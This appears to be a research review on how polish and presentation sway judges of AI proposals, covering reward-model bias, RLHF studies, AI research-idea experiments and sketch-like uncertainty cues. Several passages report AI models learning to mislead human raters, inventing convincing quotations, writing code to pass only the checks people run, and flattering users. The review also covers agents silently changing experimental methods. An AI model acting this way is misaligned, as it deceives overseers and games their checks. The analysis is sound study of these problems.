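As the bias accounts for more of the variation, the winner's score rises and its feasibility falls. A developer who watched only the scores would think the third process was the best. It is still better than choosing at random, which would give an average feasibility of zero. But with that judge, the developer would need more than 500 proposals to get a winner as feasible as the one the unbiased judge finds among 16.

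The judge values polish equally in the second and third rows. The third result is worse only because polish varies more between proposals. This could easily happen with AI, since a system can change its wording and formatting with little effort, whereas finding a layout that works for buses takes skill.

The model assumes that polish does not reduce the weight the judge gives to feasibility. If polish also halved that weight, the 0.72 in the last row would fall to 0.39. A panel that becomes less able to judge feasibility therefore selects much worse than one that only gives polished proposals a bonus.

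Training against a reward model is similar to making this selection repeatedly. Each round makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, and the next round starts from there. In the third row, the winner gains four times as much polish as feasibility, so a system that learned from such winners would improve much faster in polish than in feasibility. However, training can also produce answers unlike any in the original batch, which this model doesn't cover.

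### When polish goes with quality

The weakest assumption in the model is that polish and feasibility are independent, because polish can be a sign of care.

Suppose polish and feasibility have a correlation of 0.5. If polish has a variance of 1, the same calculation gives the winner an average feasibility of 1.33 when the judge rewards polish, compared with 1.25 when the judge ignores it. At that variance, rewarding polish helps whenever the correlation is above about 0.37. If polish has a variance of 4 and the correlation is still 0.5, the two judges do equally well.

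There is some evidence that polish and quality are connected. On Arena, models with higher benchmark scores are more popular, and Fradkin and colleagues found that this link weakens by about half once they account for the accuracy and style of the answers. They think more capable models may be popular partly because their answers are both more accurate and better formatted. But the connection between polish and quality may not last, since the freelance applications and scientific papers described earlier suggest that polish is a weaker sign of quality once AI makes it easy to produce. Training that rewards polish directly would probably weaken the connection further.

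Polish can also be useful, since a council member who understands a plan has a better chance of spotting what is wrong with it. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that raters tended to find scientific texts clearer and more exciting after a language model had revised them. But they disagreed about whether the revised texts were more trustworthy, with some strongly preferring the revised versions and others the originals.

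People also disagree about what counts as polish. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of Arena users prefer answers without a table and 46% dislike emoji, although the average user slightly likes both. Users agree more about length, with only 9% preferring shorter answers. A reward model that learns the average taste will therefore give many people formatting they don't want.

### Training that raised approval more than correctness

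Reward models can learn from human judgments to score longer answers more highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2023) that used a reward model based on upvotes from the question site Stack Exchange. The language model trained against it produced long answers of lower quality. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that frontier models are known to exploit biases in reward models, and that this contributes to sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which preference data can bias a reward model and so change a system's behaviour.

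Hosking and colleagues found a possible sign that training on human preferences also makes models sound more confident. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. But the models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

Wen and colleagues tested the effect on people directly. They applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training described earlier, to two small models and had people judge answers from before and after the training. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote code to solve a problem. The reading task had two versions, one with a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments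 and one with a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

The 35 people who judged the reading task had three minutes per question, and 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes. The researchers paid them more for correct judgments. "Wrong answers accepted" in the table is the share of incorrect answers that people thought were correct.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
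|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Human judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. In the first version of the reading task, people ended up doing worse than chance. They didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes both times, and the students wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

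Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one answer but ended up supporting the other, which gave its mistakes away. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the quotations and statistics it invented were more convincing. This is close to polish, in the sense of presentation that makes a wrong answer harder to notice.

The programs are a different case, because training made them less readable. The students accepted incorrect programs that passed the few simple tests they wrote. The model had been rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available, so it learned to do what the students were likely to check. People can therefore approve incorrect work even when training has made it look worse.

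Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found problems that change the interpretation of the original results. In the reading task, the training software cut each story so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't identify correct answers. Because the language model usually couldn't find them either, training could reward almost nothing except sounding persuasive.

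Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, the model did little better than guessing. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from giving the models the full story.

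In their partial replication, Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the experiment with human judges. They found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they didn't test how much this mattered. They still think it plausible that training on human approval can teach a system to mislead people, and note that this has happened in real products that developers optimized on user feedback.

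Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people, but better evidence about what happens when neither the system nor the source of its reward has the facts needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater who judges a street plan without knowing how long the buses are is in much the same position as a reward model that scores answers about a story without access to the text.

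## Do AI proposals that impress reviewers work when carried out?

In the first large test, reviewers scored AI-generated research ideas above human ones, but the AI ideas lost their entire lead when researchers carried the ideas out. The reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but the test didn't vary how polished the proposals were, so it can't show that polish misled them. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model. Newer AI systems can run experiments largely on their own, but they did poorly in a small test of open-ended research. Experts still find it hard to choose between research proposals from their text alone, and AI systems do worse.

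### Scores on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from an AI agent with ideas from researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Forty-nine researchers wrote one idea each, 79 reviewed ideas, and 24 did both. Each writer picked one of seven topics, such as coding, mathematics or social bias, and proposed a new way to prompt a language model. Prompting projects need little computing power, so the team could later pay people to carry them out.

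The writers had ten days and earned $300, and the five with the highest scores earned another $1,000. They spent 5.5 hours on average, and 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the writers ranked their submitted idea in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, so the study compared the AI agent's ideas with experts' ordinary ideas, not their best.

The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. For each topic, it looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas and discarded near-duplicates, which left about 200. It then ranked these by comparing them in pairs. Reviewers saw the top-ranked ideas and a second set that Si had picked by hand from the agent's output.

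The researchers took several steps to keep presentation from affecting the scores. People and AI filled in the same template, with sections for the problem, the motivation, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan, examples and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

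But the AI proposals were still about 30% longer, at 1,186 words on average against 902. People who rate AI answers tend to favour longer ones, so the extra length may have helped the AI ideas a little.

Reviewers spent about half an hour on each review and scored the ideas from 1 to 10. The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas for novelty (5.6 against 4.8), and this result held in all three main analyses. They also scored somewhat higher for excitement. For feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality, the differences between the agent's top-ranked ideas and the human ideas were small enough to be due to chance.

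The overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement, 0.73 with novelty, 0.64 with expected effectiveness and only 0.10 with feasibility. On the review form, "feasibility" meant how easily someone could carry out the idea, while "expected effectiveness" meant whether it would then work. Reviewers therefore favoured ideas they thought would work but gave little weight to how hard those ideas would be to try.

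The reviewers also agreed little with each other. The researchers repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the best and worst quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half's scores agreed. The two halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, agreement was 66% and 72% at two major AI conferences, where reviewers read papers with results.

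### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Participants could choose their topics but received a random idea within them, so they couldn't pick the idea that looked most promising. They weren't told whether their idea came from a person or an AI.

The participants had three months, worked for 103 hours on average, and delivered their code and a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. One further participant found an idea so vague that they had to invent much of the method, so the researchers dropped that project. This avoided judging the idea by a method that was largely the participant's own, but it also removed a clear case of an infeasible proposal from the results.

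A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. They judged the AI and human projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, and the code equally good, so careless work on the AI ideas probably doesn't explain the results. The table gives average scores out of ten for the same 43 ideas before and after people carried them out.

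| | AI ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 1.35 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 1.84 |
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 | 1.04 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before they were carried out, and lower on every measure afterward. Their effectiveness score fell by almost two points, while the human ideas' score barely changed. On the form for finished projects, a 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods on some tests, and a 3 means mostly no improvement. An overall score of 4 means rejection by a major conference, so the typical project from either source wasn't good enough to publish there.

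Scores fell more for AI ideas than for human ideas, and this difference was statistically significant on all four measures. The final difference between AI and human ideas was not significant on any of them when each idea counts once. For effectiveness, a gap as large as the one between 4.13 and 4.78 would occur by chance in about one in four experiments. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the final difference becomes significant on every measure in the table except novelty. But that analysis overstates the evidence, because when a method fails, all four or five of its reviewers see the same failure and their low scores are not independent.

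The results therefore show that reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

Reviewers' scores for the written proposals also poorly predicted which ideas would do well when carried out. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between scores before and after execution was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.09 for overall score. For excitement it was −0.32, so the AI ideas that reviewers had found more exciting on paper tended to score lower on excitement once carried out. The human ideas were no easier to predict, with correlations of 0.02 for effectiveness and 0.16 for overall score.

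Reviewers seem to have scored the AI ideas higher than they deserved, and they were poor at telling better ideas from worse ones, whether the ideas came from AI or people. With only 24 AI ideas, though, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction.

### Flaws that appeared only in the results

To find out what the first reviewers had missed, Si and colleagues sorted the comments from both rounds by subject. Reviewers of proposals mostly discussed novelty and likely impact. They rarely examined experimental design and almost entirely overlooked missing baselines, high resource needs and poor generalizability. Without a strong baseline, an existing method that the new one has to beat, a method can seem to work when a simpler one would do just as well.

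Many of these problems became obvious once there were results. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did little better than simply prompting the model to show empathy. A reviewer said another needed a great deal of computation. A third used different measures from earlier work, so nobody could tell whether it was an improvement. The person who carried out a fourth found that one of the datasets named in the proposal did not exist.

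Reviewers of the proposals had noticed some practical problems. In the ideation study, Si and colleagues list missing baselines, vague methods and excessive resource demands among the common complaints about AI ideas. One reviewer objected that a plan required retraining a model with 176 billion parameters. Reviewers seem to have caught problems that were plain in the proposal and missed those that could be found only by working through the plan. Some of the later complaints are also as much about the finished paper as the idea, since the person carrying out the idea could have added a stronger baseline.

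Six AI ideas were attractive partly because they proposed having people evaluate the model's output, but the participants used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. One of the six, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", proposed recruiting native speakers and cultural experts to rate the output, and a reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. In the finished project a language model did the rating, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human judges.

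Planning to use experts can make a proposal look better whether or not anyone can afford to hire them, but unaffordable evaluations explain little of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. Leaving out the six ideas made the fall slightly larger, increasing it from 1.88 to 1.92 points for effectiveness and from 1.98 to 2.01 for the overall score.

### Why polish may not be the cause

The experiment gives little evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas because they mistook good writing for good research. All the proposals had gone through the same rewriting, which should have removed most differences in fluency and formatting. Showing that polish caused the overrating would have required giving reviewers plain and polished versions of the same idea.

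Some polish may have remained after the rewriting. The AI ideas were longer and often had impressive names, such as "Differential Confidence Mapping" and "Adaptive Semantic Masking". One of the human ideas had the more modest title "Abstaining With Multilingual Knowledge", but another's title described a memory that "Ignites Mathematical Reasoning". Nobody tested whether the names affected the scores.

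The agent's method of choosing ideas could also have caused overrating. It kept the few proposals that an AI judge rated highest out of about 200 per topic. If that judge and the human reviewers shared a bias, this selection would have favored proposals that the reviewers overrated, which is the same problem that arises when picking the best of many answers. But the shared bias could just as easily be for novelty or ambition as for polish.

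Part of the fall is probably regression to the mean. An unusually high score is partly luck, so a second score tends to be closer to the average. By chance, the execution test drew AI ideas with above-average ratings and human ideas with below-average ones. Its 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the ideation study. Its 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49.

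Suppose these departures from the average came entirely from reviewers' noise. New reviewers reading the same proposals would then have given the AI ideas about 5.5 and the human ideas about 5.1. The AI ideas would have lost ground by

(6.00 − 5.5) + (5.10 − 4.83) ≈ 0.8 points

without anyone running an experiment. That is over two-fifths of the 1.83-point extra fall in effectiveness. It is an upper estimate, because some of the chosen AI ideas may really have been better than average. The remaining point or so still suggests that reviewers overrated the AI ideas, but by a rough calculation it would be on the edge of statistical significance.

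Reviewers also read different material in the two rounds, first a proposal of about a thousand words and later a four-page paper with code. In the second round, they were instructed to judge the work as a short conference paper and to rate its measured effectiveness instead of its expected effectiveness. Comparing the score drops for AI and human ideas cancels the effect of these changes only if they lowered both kinds of scores equally. They could have affected one kind of idea more, for example because a modest idea fits more easily into four pages.

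The novelty scores suggest that something like this happened. The AI ideas lost a full point for novelty after the experiments were run, even though running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original. Reviewers may have recognized similar earlier work more easily in a finished paper. Disappointing results may also have made the whole project seem less original, a reverse halo effect.

Many reviewers assumed that the proposed experiments would succeed. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", and admitted that it might not work at all. Reviewers who score this way are judging what an idea would be worth if it worked, so the score has to fall whenever the experiment fails, even if they knew the risk. This explains the falls in excitement and overall quality better than the fall in effectiveness, because reviewers were supposed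 to be predicting effectiveness from the start.

Reviewers who assume that proposals will work would overrate ambitious ideas the most, because the scores of those ideas would drop further if the ideas failed. Reviewers often described the human ideas as small extensions of known methods, and one said of a human idea that it wouldn't be groundbreaking "but it will probably work". If the AI ideas were bolder, they should have scored higher on paper and failed more often, no matter how plainly they were written. A funder who wants a few great successes might still choose the bolder ideas, but 24 projects are too few to show whether AI ideas produce more such successes.

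### Newer systems that do the research themselves

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so the size of the gap in the Stanford test is weak evidence about AI ideas today. *IdeaTaste* (2026) examines more than 90,000 proposals from six newer models. Experts who didn't know the source compared AI proposals with human papers published in 2026. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were mostly weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

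These experts evidently didn't assume that a well-presented idea would work. That is encouraging, but they were still only predicting success. The comparison also favours people, because published ideas have usually survived some testing.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had AI agents do the experiments as well. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing credit. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers had spent months on the same questions, and they then reviewed the agents' papers.

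The agents surveyed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with people stepping in only for logistical problems. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But the agents gave up on promising hypotheses after small, weak tests and settled for less interesting negative results. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

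The papers were badly written, so polish can't have hidden these failures. One reviewer called the text "dense and heavily hedged", even though the researchers had asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. One paper had no figures in its main text, while the human version had 15. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data didn't support them, although one agent concluded far too much from a few failed attempts.

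The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

This evidence covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed in similar ways. A poor result counted less directly against the idea here than in the Stanford test, where people carried out the AI ideas, because a reasonable idea could fail if the agent tested it badly.

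Even a measured result can mislead when an AI system runs the experiment. In the ideation study, Si and colleagues also tried having an agent carry out ideas. Its code ran, but the agent often skipped or changed steps in the proposed methods or the baselines used for comparison, and sometimes defined the measure of success incorrectly.

The final report of an AI project therefore needs checking, like the proposal, even when the AI system has done real experiments. The newer agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied made checking easier by supplying code to reproduce every result.

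### Choosing between two research proposals

Researchers can't spend 100 hours on every idea, so someone has to choose which to try. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI systems make this choice for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

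At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

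These are the easier cases, since the filter removed pairs that seemed close or left the researcher unsure. A council choosing between two street plans can't skip the decision because it is hard.

Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal and 6% to text that both found confusing. Clearer writing could have prevented some of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Settling many of those would take an experiment rather than clearer writing.

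The best AI system, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Most others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading systems on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

Each proposal responded to a question about AI safety. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well it answered that question, but the AI systems did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the systems' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A system's estimated probability that one proposal was better could also change by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals switched order.

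A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the AI systems had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, which matches the schedule of 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them. The AI systems apparently couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time and better tools.

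The larger limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals. The right answer in TASTE is whatever an experienced researcher preferred, and the Stanford reviewers were experienced too. An AI system that matched the researchers' preferences perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes, including any tendency to overrate bold ideas.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared research ideas that their authors had carried out with untested rewrites of the same ideas. A judge who read only the final texts, without knowing which was which, rated the rewrite higher in ten of the 26 pairs. Letting the judge look up related work did not prevent this. Since nobody ran the rewrites, some of them may have been real improvements.

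## Do sketch-like formats make judges more critical?

People say they are more willing to change a rough sketch than a finished-looking picture, and they tend to rate rough drawings lower, but there is little evidence that they find more faults in them. An AI proposal could include similar signs of being unfinished, which would help most if they showed which claims were uncertain. This would work only if the system had an incentive to mark the right claims.

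A sketchiness cue is a visible sign that a proposal is provisional, such as a wobbly line or blank area in a drawing, or a draft label or list of open questions in a written plan.

### Architects and a computer-made sketch

Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues (1996), in *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD*, surveyed about 150 architects and architecture students in several German cities. The questionnaire showed three images of one building, all made from the same 3D model: a plot, which is an exact line drawing of the kind that computer-aided design (CAD) software normally produces; an image with simple shading; and an image from a program that imitates pencil drawing.

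Only 54 people (36%) replied. The main results cover the two-thirds of them who regularly used CAD, or about 36 people.

| | Sketch | CAD plot | Shaded image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would show it to a client as a first draft | 53% | 33% | 22% |
| Would show it to a client as the final presentation | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| Would draw changes directly on it | 69% | not given | 33% |

Those who chose the sketch for a first draft mostly said it showed that the design was preliminary and kept attention off undecided details. Respondents also rated the sketch more interesting and lively than the other two images, and more likely to stimulate discussion and changes. Schumann and colleagues suggest that viewers fill vague or empty places in a picture from their own experience, which draws them into the design.

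The gap between 69% and 33% may instead arise because pencil marks show up well on white paper and badly on grey shading. The CAD plot also leaves most of the paper white, so its figure, which is missing from the table, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The architects were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody counted the changes they made or checked whether those changes improved the building. Architects draw for a living, so a client or council member might be much less willing to draw changes. The respondents found the plot clearer and easier to understand than the sketch.

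### Counting the comments

For *Sketchy Rendering for Information Visualization*, Wood, Isenberg and colleagues (2012) wrote software that draws charts as if by hand, then had 52 volunteers annotate charts online. One group saw ordinary charts, and the other saw charts that were partly or wholly sketchy. In four tasks, volunteers used a chart to make a case, for example to a company's board. In the fifth, they criticized a network diagram in which the researchers had planted eight main problems, such as wrong labels and a confusing layout.

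Volunteers made a median of seven annotations on the sketchy charts and six on the ordinary ones, not a statistically significant difference. In the criticism task, 10 of the 24 people who saw the sketchy diagram (42%) proposed a new layout, compared with 7 of the 28 others (25%). That fits the architects' answers, but a gap of that size would arise by chance in at least one experiment in five. The two groups pointed out other problems, such as a wrong legend, about equally often.

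The sketchy style may have encouraged people to redesign the diagram without making them better at spotting errors in it. It also seems to have put them in a better mood, which wouldn't necessarily make them more critical. In a general comment box, 29% of the sketchy group said the study was fun or very interesting, compared with 7% of the other group, and fewer of the sketchy group complained about it.

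The most striking result came from a task with two pie charts side by side. When both charts were ordinary, 44% of annotations referred to the left one and 45% to the right one. When the right chart was sketchy, the shares were 26% and 54%. The sketchy style apparently drew attention away from the ordinary chart and toward the sketchy one. Wood and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and the volunteers were trying to persuade a friend which cause to support, so the result is only weak evidence about how people look for faults.

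### Finish as a sign of progress

A sketch could still affect judgment by changing how settled people think a design is. Liem (2011), in *How Product Representation Types Are Perceived at the Client's End*, tested this with 14 engineers in middle management at Norwegian companies, the kind of people who commission designs. They saw four concepts for a handheld vacuum cleaner in seven formats, and rated each format from 1 to 10 for how detailed and complete it was and for how much room it left for changes. The averages below are calculated from the score distributions Liem reports.

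| Format, from early to late in the design process | Detail and completeness | Room for change |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail sketch | 2.1 | 8.7 |
| Clean line drawing | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Drawing shaded with markers | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Polished drawing made in Photoshop | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Early CAD model | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Polished CAD image | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Physical model | 7.5 | 3.5 |

The engineers thought the early CAD model was less complete and more open to change than the Photoshop drawing, even though designers normally make the CAD model later, when they know more about the product. They seem to have taken polish as a sign of progress. However, the rating combined detail with completeness, and a detailed picture deserves a high score for detail even if the design behind it is half finished. The question about room for change did not mix in detail, and it gave the same result.

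The engineers sometimes questioned a design even when they believed it was nearly finished. They raised many concerns about how the product in the Photoshop drawings would be built and manufactured. They made few comments about how the physical models would work, and Liem suggests that holding a solid object reassured people that somebody had already worked this out. He didn't collect comments on the thumbnail sketches, so his experiment can't show whether a rough format brings out more criticism than a polished one.

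Planners report similar reactions from the public. In *Sketching Techniques in Virtual Reality*, Stahre, van Raalte and Heldal had 20 Swedish architects and engineers try seven surface styles in an interactive model of a housing area, its roads and the surrounding countryside. Several complained that people expect a realistic model to be more accurate than it is, or take it as fixed. No laypeople took part in the study, so this evidence rests on the professionals' experience of them.

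The participants' favourite style was Sketch, which 41% liked best, while 19% chose the photorealistic style. They also preferred Sketch to photorealism for presentations, by 27% to 15%, whereas hardly any of the German architects would have used a sketch at that stage. But Sketch was a detailed, hand-drawn style that the researchers had intended for late in a project. The two barest styles, which they had designed for early work, came last, with 2% and 0%. The participants may therefore have liked Sketch for its polished look as much as for any sign that the plan was still open to change.

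### Lower scores for rough drawings

A sketch-like format improves judgment only if the extra objections it prompts fall mainly on plans that deserve them. Judges can also look stricter because they score all sketches lower, which is easy to mistake for closer criticism. For example, a panel might take a point off every roughly sketched street plan. Like a bonus for polish, this penalty favors polished plans over rough ones, and the panel approves fewer plans without getting better at spotting the unworkable ones.

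Macomber and Yang (2011), in *The Role of Sketch Finish and Style in User Responses*, measured how much roughness alone lowers people's liking for a drawing. They collected 584 usable responses from paid online workers. Each worker ranked four drawings of a single object (a cube, a chair or a mobile phone) from 1 (least liked) to 4 (most liked). Half the surveys used line drawings and half used shaded ones. The table gives the average ranks for the shaded drawings.

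| | Rough sketch | Sketch with construction lines | Clean sketch | CAD image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Chair | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Phone | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The rough sketch ranked last every time, and workers called it messy and incomplete. Construction lines, the guide marks that a designer would later erase, show viewers that a drawing is unfinished. They also significantly lowered a drawing's rank for all three objects.

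The clean sketch did better than the CAD image each time, although the difference was significant only for the phone. The CAD phone took two hours to make, but its average rank was barely above that of a one-minute rough sketch. Workers described the CAD images as boring and bland, and the clean sketches as realistic. So workers marked drawings down for being messy, not for being drawn by hand. However, one student made all the drawings, and a better CAD artist might have changed the result.

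Macomber and Yang asked people which images they liked, and for adjectives describing their favourite and least favourite, but not what they would change about the design. Their advice to use clean sketches to get feedback therefore assumes that people give more useful feedback on drawings they like. The German architects' answers suggest the opposite could be true. In a study of 61 academics and students, however, Tenneti (2007, *Emotive Implications of Rendering in Conceptual Design*) found that photorealistic styles were the most effective at conveying motivational content, the area in which Schumann and colleagues' sketch had done best.

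Judges can penalize AI-written text in the same way. In Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors, one version of each answer was correct but had bad grammar. Based on the ratings reported earlier, crowdworkers would prefer the clean version of the same answer 61% of the time, human experts 58% and GPT-4 98%. Bad grammar suggests carelessness more than an early draft, and GPT-4 is an old model. But if current AI judges share even part of this preference, a developer who uses them to rank proposals could discard good plans because they were written as rough notes.

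### Do people read rough lines as doubt?

A sketchiness cue can also fail because viewers don't understand it. In *Evaluating Sketchy Lines for the Visualization of Qualitative Uncertainty*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues (2012) showed people diagrams with some wobbly lines and asked what the wobble meant. The diagrams included a bar chart, a family tree and a rail map. Only 11.7% of the interpretations related to uncertainty. More often, people thought a wobbly line stood for a different kind of connection, or a quality such as a bad relationship between two relatives.

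Another 168 people chose the meaning of sketchy lines from a short list, and 22% picked uncertainty. Random guessing among the roughly five options would have produced nearly as many. Blurred lines, a more traditional sign of uncertainty, did no better, at 23%. For sketchy lines, the share was 29% in charts and family trees but only 9% in maps, where a wobbly line could be a winding track. The map result is discouraging for planners, who mostly draw physical things.

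Architects may read pencil lines as provisional because they have learned the convention, but other people probably need a label. Even when Boukhelifa and colleagues told participants that the line style stood for uncertainty, only 3% preferred the sketchy version, while 68% preferred dashes. Some participants objected that sketchy lines looked unprofessional.

Viewers also can't distinguish many levels of roughness. In another of the experiments, people estimated how sketchy a line was on a scale from 0 to 100% and were off by about 17 percentage points on average. The researchers concluded that people can reliably tell three or four levels apart. Wood and colleagues found that sketchy outlines also made people worse at comparing the sizes of two shapes. The typical error rose from about 10 to 13 percentage points for circles and by less for rectangles.

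A little roughness may matter less when the aim is to convey a general idea. *The Impact of Architectural Representations on Conveying an Intent* (Cunin, 2014) compared hand drawings, CAD models and polished renderings in a survey with about 700 responses from laypeople. The renderings conveyed the architects' intent only slightly more faithfully than the CAD models did, and Cunin concluded that simpler images were the most efficient use of an architect's time.

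### Four cues for an AI proposal

An AI system that proposes a street plan could signal that it is provisional in at least four ways.

Plain text is the simplest option, but it removes polish without showing what is uncertain. A plain document can still look final, so it resembles the CAD plot more than the pencil sketch. The cartoons in the transport survey were also plain, and nothing about them marked the policy as unfinished.

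A draft label is explicit, so nobody has to guess what it means. But like an AI label, it can't help a judge choose between proposals that all carry it, and people will probably stop noticing it. It might still make a council member more willing to ask for changes, which is useful if the proposal can still be changed.

Marking a gap in a proposal is more specific than making the whole proposal look like a sketch. For example, a note next to a tight corner on a street plan might read, "Turning circle not checked against the city's longest bus." The judge then knows what to check and who could check it.

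The last option is to vary the roughness with the system's stated confidence, for instance by drawing surveyed kerbs as solid lines and guessed ones as dashes. Because people can distinguish only a few levels, three categories such as "measured", "estimated" and "guessed" would probably work better than a sliding scale. Words and dashes would also avoid the messiness that people dislike in rough drawings.

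In Hosking and colleagues' experiment with tone, crowdworkers reported factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did when the tone was cautious, but less than a tenth as often when it was confident. Cautious wording may have made people more alert to errors, although some of their reports could have been false alarms.

Being more alert helps someone deciding whether to approve a single plan. But someone comparing two systems could be badly misled, because the more cautious system may seem to make more errors even if it makes fewer. Training a system on such judgments would teach it to sound confident.

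### Honest marks and imitation

A cue is useful only if the marked parts are more likely to be wrong than the rest. Suppose a plan contains 20 claims, of which 4 are wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 5. The reviewer's expected catch is

errors found = claims checked × share of those claims that are wrong

The invented cases below show how much depends on which claims the system marks.

| What the system marks as uncertain | Errors found by checking five claims |
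|---|---|
| Nothing, so the reviewer checks five at random | 1 on average |
| Five claims, including three of the wrong ones | 3 |
| Five claims chosen at random | 1 on average |
| Five minor claims that are all correct | 0 |

Reviewers catch three times as many errors when the marks accurately show where the system is uncertain. Marks that lead the reviewer away from every real error do harm. The reviewer may even come away impressed, having checked every marked part and found it sound. The comparison of two pie charts suggests that this misdirection is a real risk, since people who saw a sketch-like chart beside an ordinary one paid less attention to the ordinary one.

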